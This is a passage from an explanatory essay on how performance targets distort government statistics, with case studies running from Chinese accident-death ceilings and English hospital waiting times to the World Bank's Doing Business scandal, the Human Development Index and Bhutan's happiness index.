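From 2004, China's central government gave each province yearly ceilings on deaths in several kinds of accident, and officials who exceeded them could lose their chance of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that, for each type of accident, many reported death counts were just below the ceiling and far fewer were just above it.

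Honest counts would rarely look like this. A province that expects 1,000 deaths will see the total vary by about 30 from year to year through chance alone, so it should land slightly above a ceiling of 1,000 about as often as slightly below. An official can save lives by sending more police onto the roads in December or shutting a dangerous mine, but these measures aren't precise enough to bring the total to just under the ceiling. Someone who controls the reports could do that, for instance by leaving out the last few deaths or assigning them to another cause or year.

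Reported accidental deaths also fell more in provinces that gave their city officials similar incentives. Safety may have improved more there, or more people may have had a reason to hide deaths, and the reports alone are not enough to tell which. The bunching shows that some provinces near the limit manipulated their figures, but most of the decline may still have been real, since a province far below its ceiling had no need to cheat.

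Each year's ceiling depended partly on the previous year's deaths, so officials might have been tempted to report extra deaths in a good year to get a higher ceiling the next. Fisman and Wang found no sign of this, so officials evidently preferred a lower count now to an easier target later.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

English hospitals faced similar pressure over waiting times. In 2001 the government began publishing hospital ratings of zero to three stars, which depended heavily on a few targets. Chief executives of hospitals with no stars risked losing their jobs, and critics called the system "targets and terror". The longest permitted wait for a planned operation fell from 18 months in 2001 to six months at the end of 2005.

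In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described how hospitals and ambulance services gamed their targets. They found queues of ambulances outside emergency departments, and ambulance services whose recorded response times clustered just below the eight-minute target. Some services had altered the times. At the Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met the target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost some or all of their sight over two years as a result.

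Such cases show that the targets did harm in places, but not whether patients were worse off overall. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), by Carol Propper, Matt Sutton and colleagues, compares England with Scotland, which had much the same health service but did not adopt the English regime. After 2001, the share of patients in England who had waited more than six, nine or twelve months fell relative to Scotland. England did better on both published and unpublished waiting lists, though the size of the difference varied between them.

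*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), by the same team, examined care that the government monitored less closely and the health of patients leaving hospital, and found no measurable deterioration in either. This is good evidence against widespread harm, though an average across hospitals can miss a failure like Bristol's at a single hospital. A public inquiry partly blamed managers' preoccupation with targets and finances for the appalling neglect of many patients at Stafford Hospital between 2005 and 2009.

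A later study, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023) by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, suggests that the four-hour target in emergency departments saved lives. The study used the bunching of patients just before the four-hour limit to work out which patients the target had affected. The target shortened their waits by about 19 minutes and reduced their deaths by about 14 per cent. Doctors also admitted more of them to hospital, some perhaps only to meet the target, and this raised costs. But deaths are a much better audit measure than waiting times, because doctors could not meet the target by reporting fewer deaths. Bunching signals false reports in China, but here it was mostly a sign that staff were hurrying, because a hospital can control when a patient leaves far more precisely than a province can control how many people die.

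### Longer lives and healthy years

Life expectancy counts a year in severe pain as a full year. This gap between the indicator and welfare exists by construction, and statisticians try to measure it with healthy life expectancy. The World Health Organization gives each year a value between 0 and 1 according to how much illness reduces people's health at that age, then adds up the years. Someone who lives to 80 and spends the last 20 years with a condition that takes away 30 per cent of full health has

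80 − (20 × 0.3) = 74 healthy years

The gap is six years, although the person was ill for 20. Britain's statistical office instead asks people whether their general health is good, and finds a gap of nearly 20 years. Because the size of the gap depends heavily on the definition, only figures calculated in the same way can show whether it is growing.

Armin Garmany and Andre Terzic found in *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States* (2024) that the average gap between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy grew from 8.5 years in 2000 to 9.6 in 2019. The World Health Organization estimated the gap at 9.5 years for 2021, when the pandemic had lowered both measures. Most of the growth since 2000 reflects longer lives. Life expectancy rose from about 67 to about 73, and if people had lost the same share of their longer lives to illness, the gap would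 have widened to about 9.3 years.

Ernest Gruenberg, a psychiatrist, warned in 1977 that medicine was keeping chronically ill people alive without curing them. In 1980 the physician James Fries predicted the opposite, that people would fall ill later and spend fewer years ill before they died. The global figures fit Gruenberg's view slightly better, but the gap between lifespan and healthy life can widen even when patients are better off. If a drug gives a heart patient five more years at 70 per cent of full health, it adds five years to lifespan and three and a half to healthy life, so the gap grows by a year and a half.

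No study seems to show that targeting longevity widened the gap between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy. Such a study would have to compare places where officials had strong reasons to raise life expectancy with places where they did not, and there are hardly any places of the first kind. Garmany and Terzic found the widest gap, 12.4 years, in the United States, where no official's job depends on life expectancy. Cuba comes closest to a test, and Geloso and colleagues say that it performs less well on healthy life expectancy than on infant mortality. But Cuban doctors had targets for infant deaths, and a child who survives infancy in good health adds almost as much to healthy life expectancy as to life expectancy.

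## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's ease of doing business ranking was a composite indicator that combined 41 measures of business regulation into one score, unlike growth, pass rates and waiting times, which each measure roughly one thing. The Bank, which lends to governments for development, published its first separate Doing Business report in 2004 and hoped that governments would compete to improve. Many openly tried to raise their rank. In 2021 the Bank closed the ranking after investigators found that its staff had altered the figures.

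### One imaginary firm in 190 countries

By 2020 the ranking covered ten areas of regulation, including starting a business, getting electricity, paying taxes and enforcing contracts. To make countries comparable, the Bank described an imaginary firm and asked local experts what the rules would require of it. The firm was usually a locally owned limited company in the country's largest business city, according to *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), a review the Bank commissioned from outside economists. For the tax questions the firm made ceramic flowerpots, and for the insolvency questions it ran a hotel.

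The experts were mostly lawyers, accountants and similar professionals. They had to assume that the firm obeyed every rule, even where real firms ignored the rules. On average, more than seven experts answered for each area in each country, but in 14 per cent of cases only one or two did.

The Bank then put each measure on a scale from 0 for the worst performance to 100 for the best:

score = 100 × (worst value − country's value) ÷ (worst value − best value)

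Doing Business averaged these scores within each area, then averaged the ten areas with equal weight and ranked countries by the result. The equal weights had little justification, though they are common in composite indicators. One component of the contracts area covered both whether a court could seize a defendant's movable property before trial and whether a woman's testimony counted as much as a man's.

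Averaging also allows complete substitution, so a government could make up for slow courts with simpler tax forms. Suppose firms pay taxes 63 times a year in the worst country, 3 times in the best and 33 times in a third country, which therefore scores 50. If the third country lets firms combine their payments, so that they make only 9 a year, its score rises to 90. The number of payments was one of four components in the tax area, and tax was one of ten areas, so the overall gain is

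40 ÷ 4 ÷ 10 = 1 point

Firms save some paperwork but owe as much tax as before. Yet a one-point change in score could move a country many places in the ranking, because many countries had nearly the same score. In the 2018 edition, a change of slightly less than one point moved China seven places.

Critics also objected to what the score rewarded. It ignored most of what businesses need from a government, such as good roads, public safety and a skilled workforce, and it treated lower business taxes as better. The Bank partly addressed these criticisms. It stopped giving extra credit for total tax rates below about 26 per cent of profits, and it dropped a measure of employment law from the ranking because the measure counted the costs of protecting workers but not the benefits.

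Such changes could also move a country's rank when its laws had stayed the same. Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, complained about this publicly in January 2018. Journalists took him to be alleging political bias, but the World Bank (2018) quoted him clarifying that he had not meant to. After the ranking ended, Romer wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had been right to worry about how easily someone could manipulate the ranks.

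### Governments that set out to climb

*The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, reports that Russia aimed for the top 20 in the ranking, Indonesia for the top 40 and Morocco for the top 50. Rwanda wrote a Doing Business indicator into its national development strategy. A target rank is harder to reach than a target score, because places are limited and other countries are competing for them. In 2017 the Bank's researchers found that China had improved in absolute terms but dropped seven places, because the countries ranked near it had improved more.

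India rose steeply in the ranking in the later 2010s. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, describe how its government coordinated several agencies to raise its position. The Bank credited India with more reforms between 2010 and 2020 than all but four other countries. But the Bank looked at only two cities even in the largest countries, so India's score came from the rules in Delhi and Mumbai. Reforms there could raise the rank of a country of more than a billion people without affecting businesses elsewhere.

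Governments had good reasons to care about the ranking, even though no treaty or law attached a reward to it. In an experiment by Doshi and colleagues, a country's rank affected how professional investors saw its investment opportunities. The Bank used the indicators in 681 lending projects worth $15.5 billion, for example to justify a loan or to monitor its results. Other well-known indices, including the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index, also used Doing Business data.

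Some governments made useful simplifications. Others, Alfaro and colleagues heard, made minor technical changes that improved their rank with little effort. A few went against sound advice from the Bank's own experts, particularly on tax, because following it would have lowered their score in the Bank's ranking, which is a rather perverse form of diversion.

The Bank's staff also believed that officials in several countries had told the local experts how to answer. Nobody has documented these cases publicly, so it is hard to say how common they were. But the report sometimes printed the experts' names, and where only one or two lawyers answered for a whole country, an official would have had few people to pressure.

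### Official times and what firms experienced

The Bank also runs the Enterprise Surveys, in which managers of real firms report how long procedures took them. Governments were not competing over these answers, so the surveys can serve as an audit measure. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared Doing Business's official times with the survey answers for operating licences, construction permits and imports, and found that the official times were a poor guide to what firms reported. Alfaro and colleagues note that, for starting a business, the correlation between official and reported times across countries was close to zero, so official times of 30 days in one country and 90 in another were almost no help in predicting where firms waited longer.

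Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. Doing Business asked how long it would take to register a new firm, while the surveys asked existing firms about any operating licence they had applied for in the previous two years. The surveys also miss people who gave up before they had a firm. But Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett think the main reason is that strict rules and weak enforcement let firms make deals with officials. A firm with a friend in the ministry can get its permit in a week while its competitor waits months under the same law.

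An earlier study of Africa, *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010), supports this explanation. It found that the gap between official and actual conditions grew as the formal rules became more burdensome. Firms often avoided the official cost of compliance, but they paid to do so.

This gap was built into the method, because the experts described the rules rather than what happened in practice. A comparison at one point in time cannot show whether competition over the ranking widened the gap, but it does show why the score was easy to raise without helping anyone. Suppose the law allows 90 days for a permit that most firms get in 20 through a contact. A new law that cuts the official time to 30 days improves the country's score but makes no difference to those firms. Firms without a contact may gain, if officials obey the new law.

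### Did the reforms do any good?

The World Bank (2020) defended the ranking by saying that it helped countries to "generate reform momentum". Governments did change many rules, and some of these changes probably helped. Alfaro and colleagues cite a study of Portugal, where making it much cheaper to start a firm led to more new firms and more jobs. Simeon Djankov, one of the ranking's founders, had good reason to worry about overregulation, because he had seen in the former Soviet bloc how it could waste people's talent for business.

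There is little evidence, though, that reforms aimed at the score made people better off. The Bank's website listed published research supporting nine indicators, but most of it showed only that countries with better scores also had better outcomes, such as less corruption or more trade. Well-run countries might have both for other reasons. Only one of these papers, on credit, examined whether outcomes improved when a country's score did. Miriam Bruhn and David McKenzie, two economists at the Bank, reviewed a decade of efforts to make it easier for very small businesses to register. Most of these efforts increased the number of registered firms only modestly or not at all.

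The Bank's long lists of reforms are good evidence that the ranking influenced governments, but they don't tell us much about whether that influence was beneficial, because the Bank counted a change as a reform if it improved the score. The case for the ranking is strongest for rules that are pure nuisances, such as a requirement that firms file a form in person for no reason. Removing such a rule helps a little even if it creates no jobs, and a minister who had ignored it for years might act to gain three places in the ranking.

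### Nine altered figures

In June 2020 members of the Doing Business team reported that the 2018 and 2020 editions contained improper changes. The Bank paused publication in August and asked its internal auditors to investigate. According to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), nine of the 15 team members the auditors interviewed said they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight said they had done so. The Bank published corrected results in December (Bloomberg, *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*).

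| Edition | Country | What staff changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | Improved three figures | Ranked 78th instead of 85th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | Improved two figures | Became the country that had improved most |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | Improved one figure | None on its rank |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Left out three reforms | Fell out of the ten most improved |

Nine figures are a tiny share of the roughly 490,000 that the report drew on each year, but the Bank's review looked only at changes staff made after a draft had circulated within the Bank for comment. Each result was supposed to pass three checks before that stage, and 37 per cent of results in the 2018 edition had no complete record of them. Alterations made before the draft circulated could therefore have gone unnoticed.

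The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), is based on a review of 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China's support mattered. Chinese officials had complained for months that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. A draft that October put China at 85th, and a leader of the team approved it for printing on October 16. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, discussed adding Hong Kong's data to China's. A simulation showed that this would lift China to 70th.

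According to Machen and colleagues, Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, ruled out using Hong Kong, for political reasons, and asked for another solution. Someone suggested counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same method would have raised other countries too. So a small group, working with Djankov, then Georgieva's adviser, looked for figures they could change with some justification and the "least damage" to the rest of the report. One figure depended on a Chinese law on loans secured against property. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had one like it, so the team could give China more credit without affecting anyone else. With two other changes, this brought China back to 78th.

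The investigators reported that Georgieva later thanked a director for doing his "bit for multilateralism" and collected a copy of the report from a manager's home. Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, said in a statement that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (IMF, 2021). She also denied asking Djankov to get involved. The fund's board reviewed the matter and kept her on, saying that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" an improper role (Kurtenbach, 2021). The board did not offer another explanation for the changed figures. Machen and colleagues had not claimed that she picked the figures herself.

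Kim told the investigators that his staff might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction to improve it. The investigators found no proof that he had ordered the changes, but thought his aides were probably trying to do what they believed he wanted. Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 edition, but the investigators did not believe him because emails and the building's entry-gate records contradicted his account. They added that they were not accusing officials of China or any other country of acting improperly.

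By 2019 Djankov was a director in the Bank's research department. A draft for the 2020 edition ranked Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia as the second most improved. According to the investigators, Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan down, and when a check confirmed Jordan's figures, the team raised Saudi Arabia's instead. Djankov said the idea came from two senior officials responsible for the region, who denied it.

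He also had the team leave out three of Azerbaijan's reforms. He defended this by saying he suspected the government of influencing the local experts, but the team had already checked the figures and found most of them sound. His suspicion may have been sincere, but a ranking is not very reliable if one manager can overrule the evidence because he distrusts a government.

People in the Chinese provinces falsified the growth figures used to judge them, whereas in the cases that investigators documented here, the Bank falsified data about the countries it was judging. The Bank wanted capital from China, and it earned fees from Saudi Arabia for advice that included how to improve the country's ranking. Djankov had also given a speech in Saudi Arabia in January 2019 predicting that the advice would produce results. Having outsiders do the measuring often helps, but these outsiders had a great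 deal to gain from the countries they were ranking.

Staff who objected had little protection. Some worked on short contracts and feared that if they lost their jobs, they would lose the right to stay in the United States. Staff also had few written rules to appeal to. Nobody could produce a rule that barred Djankov from bringing forward a change in method weeks before publication, after he learned that the change would lower Azerbaijan's score.

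### The end of the ranking

The Bank released the investigators' report on 16 September 2021 and discontinued Doing Business the same day, saying that trust in its research was "vital" (World Bank, 2021). Alfaro and colleagues had just recommended that the Bank keep collecting the data, which they considered uniquely valuable, but drop the overall score and the ranks, which invited interference.

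An independent panel had given similar advice in 2013, but the Bank's management refused. Management argued that the ranking attracted attention and that if the Bank stopped producing it, someone else would produce one from the same data. Both points were probably correct. Alfaro and colleagues replied that a ranking by someone else would carry less weight with the Bank and its clients, which they saw as an advantage.

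### B-READY

The Bank's replacement is Business Ready, or B-READY. The first edition, in 2024, covered 50 economies, and the second, released in December 2025, covered 101. Asia-Plus' *World Bank assesses global business climate* (2026) reports that the Bank expected to include 164 in the 2026 edition. The Bank aims for about 180 by 2027.

B-READY gives each economy three separate scores, for the quality of its regulations, the public services that support them, and how efficiently firms can operate in practice. According to the World Bank's *General Methodology*, experts supply the information for the first two, while the third comes from the Enterprise Surveys of firms. This is the clearest improvement on Doing Business, because a government can no longer get top marks on all three scores by rewriting laws that officials don't follow. B-READY also considers the interests of workers, consumers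 and the environment, not just those of the individual firm.

The 2025 edition of B-READY drew on 58,000 firms, or about 570 per economy, and hundreds of firms would be much harder to pressure than a handful of lawyers. The expert survey has improved less. Nearly 5,000 experts answered, or about 50 per economy, and B-READY covers ten topics. If each expert answered on only one topic, each economy had about five experts per topic, no more than before.

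The Bank publishes its data and a manual of procedures and safeguards, so staff have the written rules they lacked in 2019. These rules should make it easier to refuse an improper request from a manager. They are less certain to help if the request comes from the Bank's leadership while the Bank is negotiating with a major shareholder.

The World Bank's new business climate survey has no single headline rank. Lawder's *World Bank launches new business climate survey* reports that Hungary, Estonia and Singapore each led one of the three categories in the first edition. But governments and newspapers soon made their own overall rankings. The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026) reports that the head of the Philippine agency against red tape welcomed the country's overall place, 53rd out of 101. The Rwandan newspaper The New Times celebrated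 its country's first place in Africa in *Rwanda takes top spot in Africa's 2025 business rankings*. The Bank's management had predicted that others would make such rankings, though a rank that the Bank does not publish may still matter less to investors and lenders.

It is too early to say whether B-READY resists distortion better than Doing Business did. At most 50 of the 101 economies in the second edition had an earlier score, and the Bank is still adjusting the method. The firm surveys should eventually make a test possible. If a country's score for regulation rises between editions while its firms report the same delays, its government has probably been improving the rules only on paper. However, the surveys now count towards a published score, so more depends on their results than when Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett used them to check Doing Business.

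## The Human Development Index and the United Nations dashboard of 2026

Doing Business took a plain average of everything it measured, so a government could make up for slow courts with simpler tax forms. The Human Development Index (HDI), the best-known alternative to GDP, had the same weakness for its first twenty years. The economists Mahbub ul Haq and Amartya Sen developed it for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which has published it since 1990. In 2010 UNDP changed the formula so that a high score in one area would no longer fully make up for a low score in another. The change set off an argument about the value that the formula assigns to a year of life.

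### How the index works

The HDI combines a country's scores for health, education and income. Health means life expectancy at birth. Education covers the years of schooling that adults have had and the years that a child starting school can expect. Income means gross national income per head, which is close to GDP but depends on who receives the money rather than where they earn it. As UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain, statisticians put each measure on a scale from 0 to 1:

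score = (country's value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, adults' schooling from 0 to 15 years, expected schooling from 0 to 18 years and income from $100 to $75,000. Income enters as a logarithm, so doubling it adds the same amount to the score of a poor country as to that of a middle-income one. The education score is the plain average of the two schooling scores. The index is then

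HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

In 2023 people in Benin could expect to live 60.8 years, which gives a health score of 40.8 ÷ 65, or 0.628. The country scored 0.396 on education and 0.550 on income, which was $3,806 per head. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root gives an HDI of 0.515, which UNDP classifies as low.

National income above $75,000 per person does not raise a country's score on the Human Development Index. Nine countries were over that limit in 2023, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore. The limit probably improves the index for a country like Singapore, whose GDP greatly overstates its welfare.

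### From the arithmetic to the geometric mean

Until 2010 UNDP combined the three scores using the arithmetic mean, which is their sum divided by three. Since then it has used the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. The two means are equal only when all three scores are the same.

| | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven country | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
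| Even country | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The two means differ in how much substitution they allow. In an arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in health always cancels a loss of 0.1 in income. A geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so the uneven country gains as much by raising its income score from 0.30 to 0.33 as by raising its health score from 0.90 to 0.99. Each point of income, its weakest dimension, therefore counts three times as much as a point of health.

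Suppose the uneven country's income score then halves to 0.15, while health and education rise to a perfect 1. Its arithmetic mean rises slightly to 0.72, but its geometric mean falls to 0.53, even with the highest possible scores in health and education. The geometric mean still does not set a floor, a minimum that one component must reach whatever the others score. Gains in other components can easily offset a small loss, and only large losses become impossible to offset.

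### Fifty-one cents for a year of life

Any index that combines longevity with income puts a price on a year of life, whether or not its designers intend to. The price is the extra income that would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, complained that UNDP had never discussed these prices and had now made them worse. Martin Ravallion was then in charge of development research at the World Bank. With today's limits, the geometric formula implies

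value of a year = income × ln(income ÷ 100) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For Benin this comes to about $340, or 9 per cent of average income. An arithmetic mean with the same limits would give $388.

At the bottom of the income scale, the formula implies a very low dollar value for a year of life. In a country with a life expectancy of 50 and an income of $110 per person, just above the formula's minimum, the income score is so close to zero that one more dollar raises it by almost 10 percent. Raising the health score by 10 percent would take three more years of life expectancy, so an extra year adds about as much to the index as 35 cents of income.

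Ravallion calculated that in 2010 the index valued an extra year of life in Zimbabwe at $0.51, against about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would therefore have improved its score. The next lowest value was Liberia's, at $5.51, or 1.7 per cent of its average income, compared with around 10 per cent in rich countries. The switch to the geometric mean had lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries, but it had raised the value of education. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) reports that the implied value of extra schooling is many times what schooling adds to the economy.

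Francisco Rodríguez, who led research at the UNDP office behind the index, replied in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that Ravallion had misread it. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities to lead lives they value, and not how much they enjoy those lives or what they would pay to extend them. A little money greatly expands the opportunities of someone who lacks food and shelter, but barely expands those of someone rich. The huge gap between Zimbabwe and Qatar thus mostly reflects how little an extra dollar matters in Qatar. Rodríguez also defended the new formula with the example of an HIV epidemic, after which he said a country ought to care more about health than before. The old formula gave a point of health the same value however bad health became.

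Ravallion (2010) disagreed in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*. He asked why Rodríguez cared how much substitution the index allowed if its trade-offs were irrelevant, since substitution is a matter of trade-offs. He also denied that limiting substitution required such low values for life. He preferred an index devised by Satya Chakravarty, which raises each score to a power below one (for example, takes its square root) before averaging. That index also rewards balanced scores. Ravallion's version of it did not take the logarithm of income.

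The choice of formula makes little difference to how countries rank. Rodríguez calculated that the new formula lowered Africa's average from 64.1 to 62.3 per cent of the world's. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* found that the rival formulas rank most countries similarly. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* concluded that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings.

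Rodríguez was right that income matters more to people who have almost none, and Jones and Klenow's measure also puts a lower value on a year of life in a poor country. But 51 cents is hard to defend under any theory, and it resulted mainly from where UNDP had set the bottom of the income scale. This matters little when the HDI is only used to compare countries, but a minister whose career depended on it would have an incentive to let clinics close if doing so raised incomes by a dollar.

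### Weak pressure and poor data

Hardly anyone's career depends on the HDI. Politicians boast about their country's rank, as Canada's prime minister Jean Chrétien did until Canada lost first place in 2001, and newspapers report the rankings as a contest. But a government gains little beyond prestige by moving up.

UNDP's country categories have had somewhat larger consequences. Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer report in *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error* that from 2001 the drug company Merck offered discounts of up to 90 per cent to countries with low human development and 75 per cent to those in the medium category. Ireland concentrated its aid on the low category. Because these benefits went to countries with worse scores, a health minister might have preferred a score just below the 0.5 cutoff for the medium category, even if the prime minister wanted one just above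 it.

Wolff and colleagues also found that the scores of developing countries were spread fairly evenly in 1990 but had bunched around 0.5 and 0.8 by 2006. These were the cut-offs UNDP used to divide low from medium and medium from high. In China's reports of accidental deaths, bunching just below the ceiling was strong evidence of manipulation. Bunching around a cut-off is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that countries were trying to end up on one particular side.

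Governments also have limited control over the final score. UNDP takes its figures from the World Bank, UNESCO and the UN's population division, and fills some gaps with its own estimates. These sources still draw on national statistics, so figures exaggerated for other reasons can distort the HDI. African schools that exaggerated enrolment to get more funding may have raised their countries' figures for expected schooling, and Chinese mayors who exaggerated growth may have raised China's figure for national income. The formula reduces the effect of such errors. Overstating income by 10 per cent raises a typical country's HDI by only about 0.005.

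Even honestly reported figures were unreliable. Wolff and colleagues compared UNDP's original data with later revisions, recalculated scores using older formulas, and examined how UNDP set the cut-offs between categories. They found that 11 per cent of countries could be in the wrong category because of data revisions, 21 per cent because of changes in the formula and 34 per cent because of inconsistent cut-offs. The typical error in a country's score ranged from 0.03 for the United States to 0.11 for Niger. Published ranks were off by nine places on average.

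UNDP's estimates of a country's past HDI can change substantially. In 2000 it put Portugal's HDI for 1975 at 0.73, below Venezuela's. By 2006 it had raised that figure to 0.79, well above Venezuela's. The Portuguese government was not trying to improve its record for a year three decades earlier, so the change is ordinary measurement error. Anyone looking for distortion in the HDI has to distinguish it from errors of this size.

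The Royal Economic Society's *The Questionable Reliability Of International Statistics* (2011) reports that the researchers urged UNDP to abolish the categories, partly because the cut-offs could give countries an incentive to manipulate their data. UNDP replied that its revised method and categories were robust. It now uses four categories, with boundaries fixed since 2014 at 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80. Fixing them removes one source of error, but a country with a score near a boundary may still be misclassified.

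Small changes in the index therefore need careful interpretation. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. At the current pace, the world would reach very high human development around 2060 instead of around 2030. Errors in individual countries' data partly cancel out in a global average, and the slowdown is large enough to take seriously. But if later revisions raised the annual gain from 0.001 to 0.002, the projected time to reach that level would halve.

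The HDI has influenced debate for 36 years, and no one has shown that a government falsified data to raise it. The simplest explanation is that few officials had enough to gain from doing so, not that the index is hard to distort.

### India's ranked districts

India has made a composite indicator of development a more direct target. In January 2018 its prime minister launched the Aspirational Districts Programme in 117 of the country's least developed districts. NITI Aayog, a government think tank, tracks the districts' progress on 49 indicators and encourages them to compete, according to its *Aspirational Districts Programme / Aspirational Blocks Programme*.

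The ranking is based on improvement rather than level. In Sahebganj, a district in the state of Jharkhand, 48 per cent of births took place in a health facility, compared with 82 per cent in the best district in the state and 100 per cent in the best in the country. Sahebganj would have stayed near the bottom of a ranking by level for years, whatever its officials did, but it could come first in a ranking by progress.

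Countercurrents' *What is missing from UNDP India's appraisal report on ADP* (2021) lists the weights.

| Area | Weight | Indicators | Average weight per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and nutrition | 30% | 13 | 2.3% |
| Education | 30% | 8 | 3.8% |
| Agriculture and water | 20% | 10 | 2.0% |
| Finance and skills | 10% | 11 | 0.9% |
| Basic infrastructure | 10% | 7 | 1.4% |

An average education indicator counts four times as much as an average indicator of finance and skills. An official who wanted to climb the ranking would therefore try to improve schools first, unless progress there was much harder. This is diversion, but the government may have intended it, since it can use weights to tell officials what matters most.

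Misreporting is a more serious risk. NITI Aayog (2018) planned for districts to enter their own figures from April 2018 and for the rankings to start in May, so officials would supply the data used to judge their own performance. Ranking districts by progress also gives officials a reason to report a poor starting figure and a good later one.

NITI Aayog added an outside check for the second ranking. Its partners surveyed more than 100,000 households in June 2018, roughly 900 per district, according to the news site Indian Bureaucracy. The organisers used the results to check the most important figures and to supply nine others that districts did not collect regularly. The Aspirational Districts Programme's *Deep Dive* presents the survey's findings with the second ranking, which drew on 81 data points.

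A survey of that size would be a good check on reported births in health facilities, because a mother has little reason to lie about where she gave birth. It is less useful for figures the interviewers did not ask about, and an official who knows which figures they will check can exaggerate the rest. The programme's design alone cannot show whether officials inflated their figures. The best test would be to see whether the gap between the districts' own entries and the survey results grows over several rounds.

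### Bhutan's sufficiency thresholds

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index limits substitution in a different way. It is based on long interviews about nine areas of life, including health, education, living standards, use of time, culture and the quality of government. In *A Short Guide to Gross National Happiness Index* (2012), Karma Ura, Sabina Alkire and Tshoki Zangmo set a level that counts as enough for each of 33 indicators. So someone who sleeps ten hours gets the same credit as someone who sleeps eight, and a millionaire gets no more for income than a person who is comfortably off.

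The index counts a person as happy if he has enough in at least 66 per cent of the indicators, by weight. It then adds partial credit for everyone else:

index = share of people who are happy + (share who are not × average sufficiency among them)

In 2010, 40.9 per cent of Bhutanese were happy in this sense, and the other 59.1 per cent had enough in 56.6 per cent of the indicators on average. The index was therefore 0.409 + (0.591 × 0.566), or 0.743.

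These thresholds prevent a surplus from making up for a shortage. Under the HDI, a country can offset poor schooling with higher income until it reaches $75,000 per head. In Bhutan's index, extra income stops counting much sooner, so a government that wants to raise the index has to provide more of what people still lack. Bhutan also applies the thresholds to individuals, so making the rich richer cannot hide their neighbours' poverty, as a rise in average income can.

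But the index does not require people to have enough in any particular indicator, so someone can fall short in a third of them, perhaps including health, and still count as fully happy. The 66 per cent line also creates the problem American schools had with pupils near the pass mark. Someone with enough in 64 per cent of the indicators adds 0.64 of a person to the index, while someone over the line adds a whole person. Officials rewarded for raising the index would do best to find people just under the line and help them get enough in one more indicator.

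Bhutan conducted full Gross National Happiness surveys only in 2010, 2015 and 2022, which is too seldom to judge a minister by the results. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP lists Bhutan among the countries that have kept wellbeing measures in use by building them into the ordinary work of government. This gives the measures some influence, but less than they would have if officials were promoted or dismissed over the results.

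### If governments targeted happiness

In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007), Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, two economists who have done much to establish research on happiness, argued against making average life satisfaction a government's goal. That goal might appeal to someone who doubts the weights and thresholds in these indices. Frey and Stutzer think happiness surveys have worked fairly well partly because little depended on them. Once a government tried to raise average happiness, politicians would have a reason to manipulate the figure or replace it with a more flattering one, and people would have a reason to answer strategically.

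The danger from politicians seems greater to me than the danger from strategic answers—and Frey and Stutzer's own argument about incentives suggests why.

One respondent among a thousand barely affects the average, so he gains almost nothing by lying unless a campaign persuades many others to lie too. A government can choose the wording of the question, the order of the questions and the month of the survey. It can also leave out prisoners and people in care homes, which would be selection.

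This remains a prediction, because no government has made officials' pay or promotion depend mainly on reported happiness. The closest evidence comes from audit measures such as the patient survey of waiting times in English emergency departments, which was useful because hospitals had no target for patients' answers. Frey and Stutzer would rather use happiness research to inform voters and improve political institutions than give governments a number to maximise. Their argument is compatible with publishing the number.

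### Thirty-one indicators

In 2024 the member states of the United Nations asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. The Secretary-General appointed a group of 14 experts, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, and the group published its proposal on 7 May 2026 (United Nations, *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators*, 2026).

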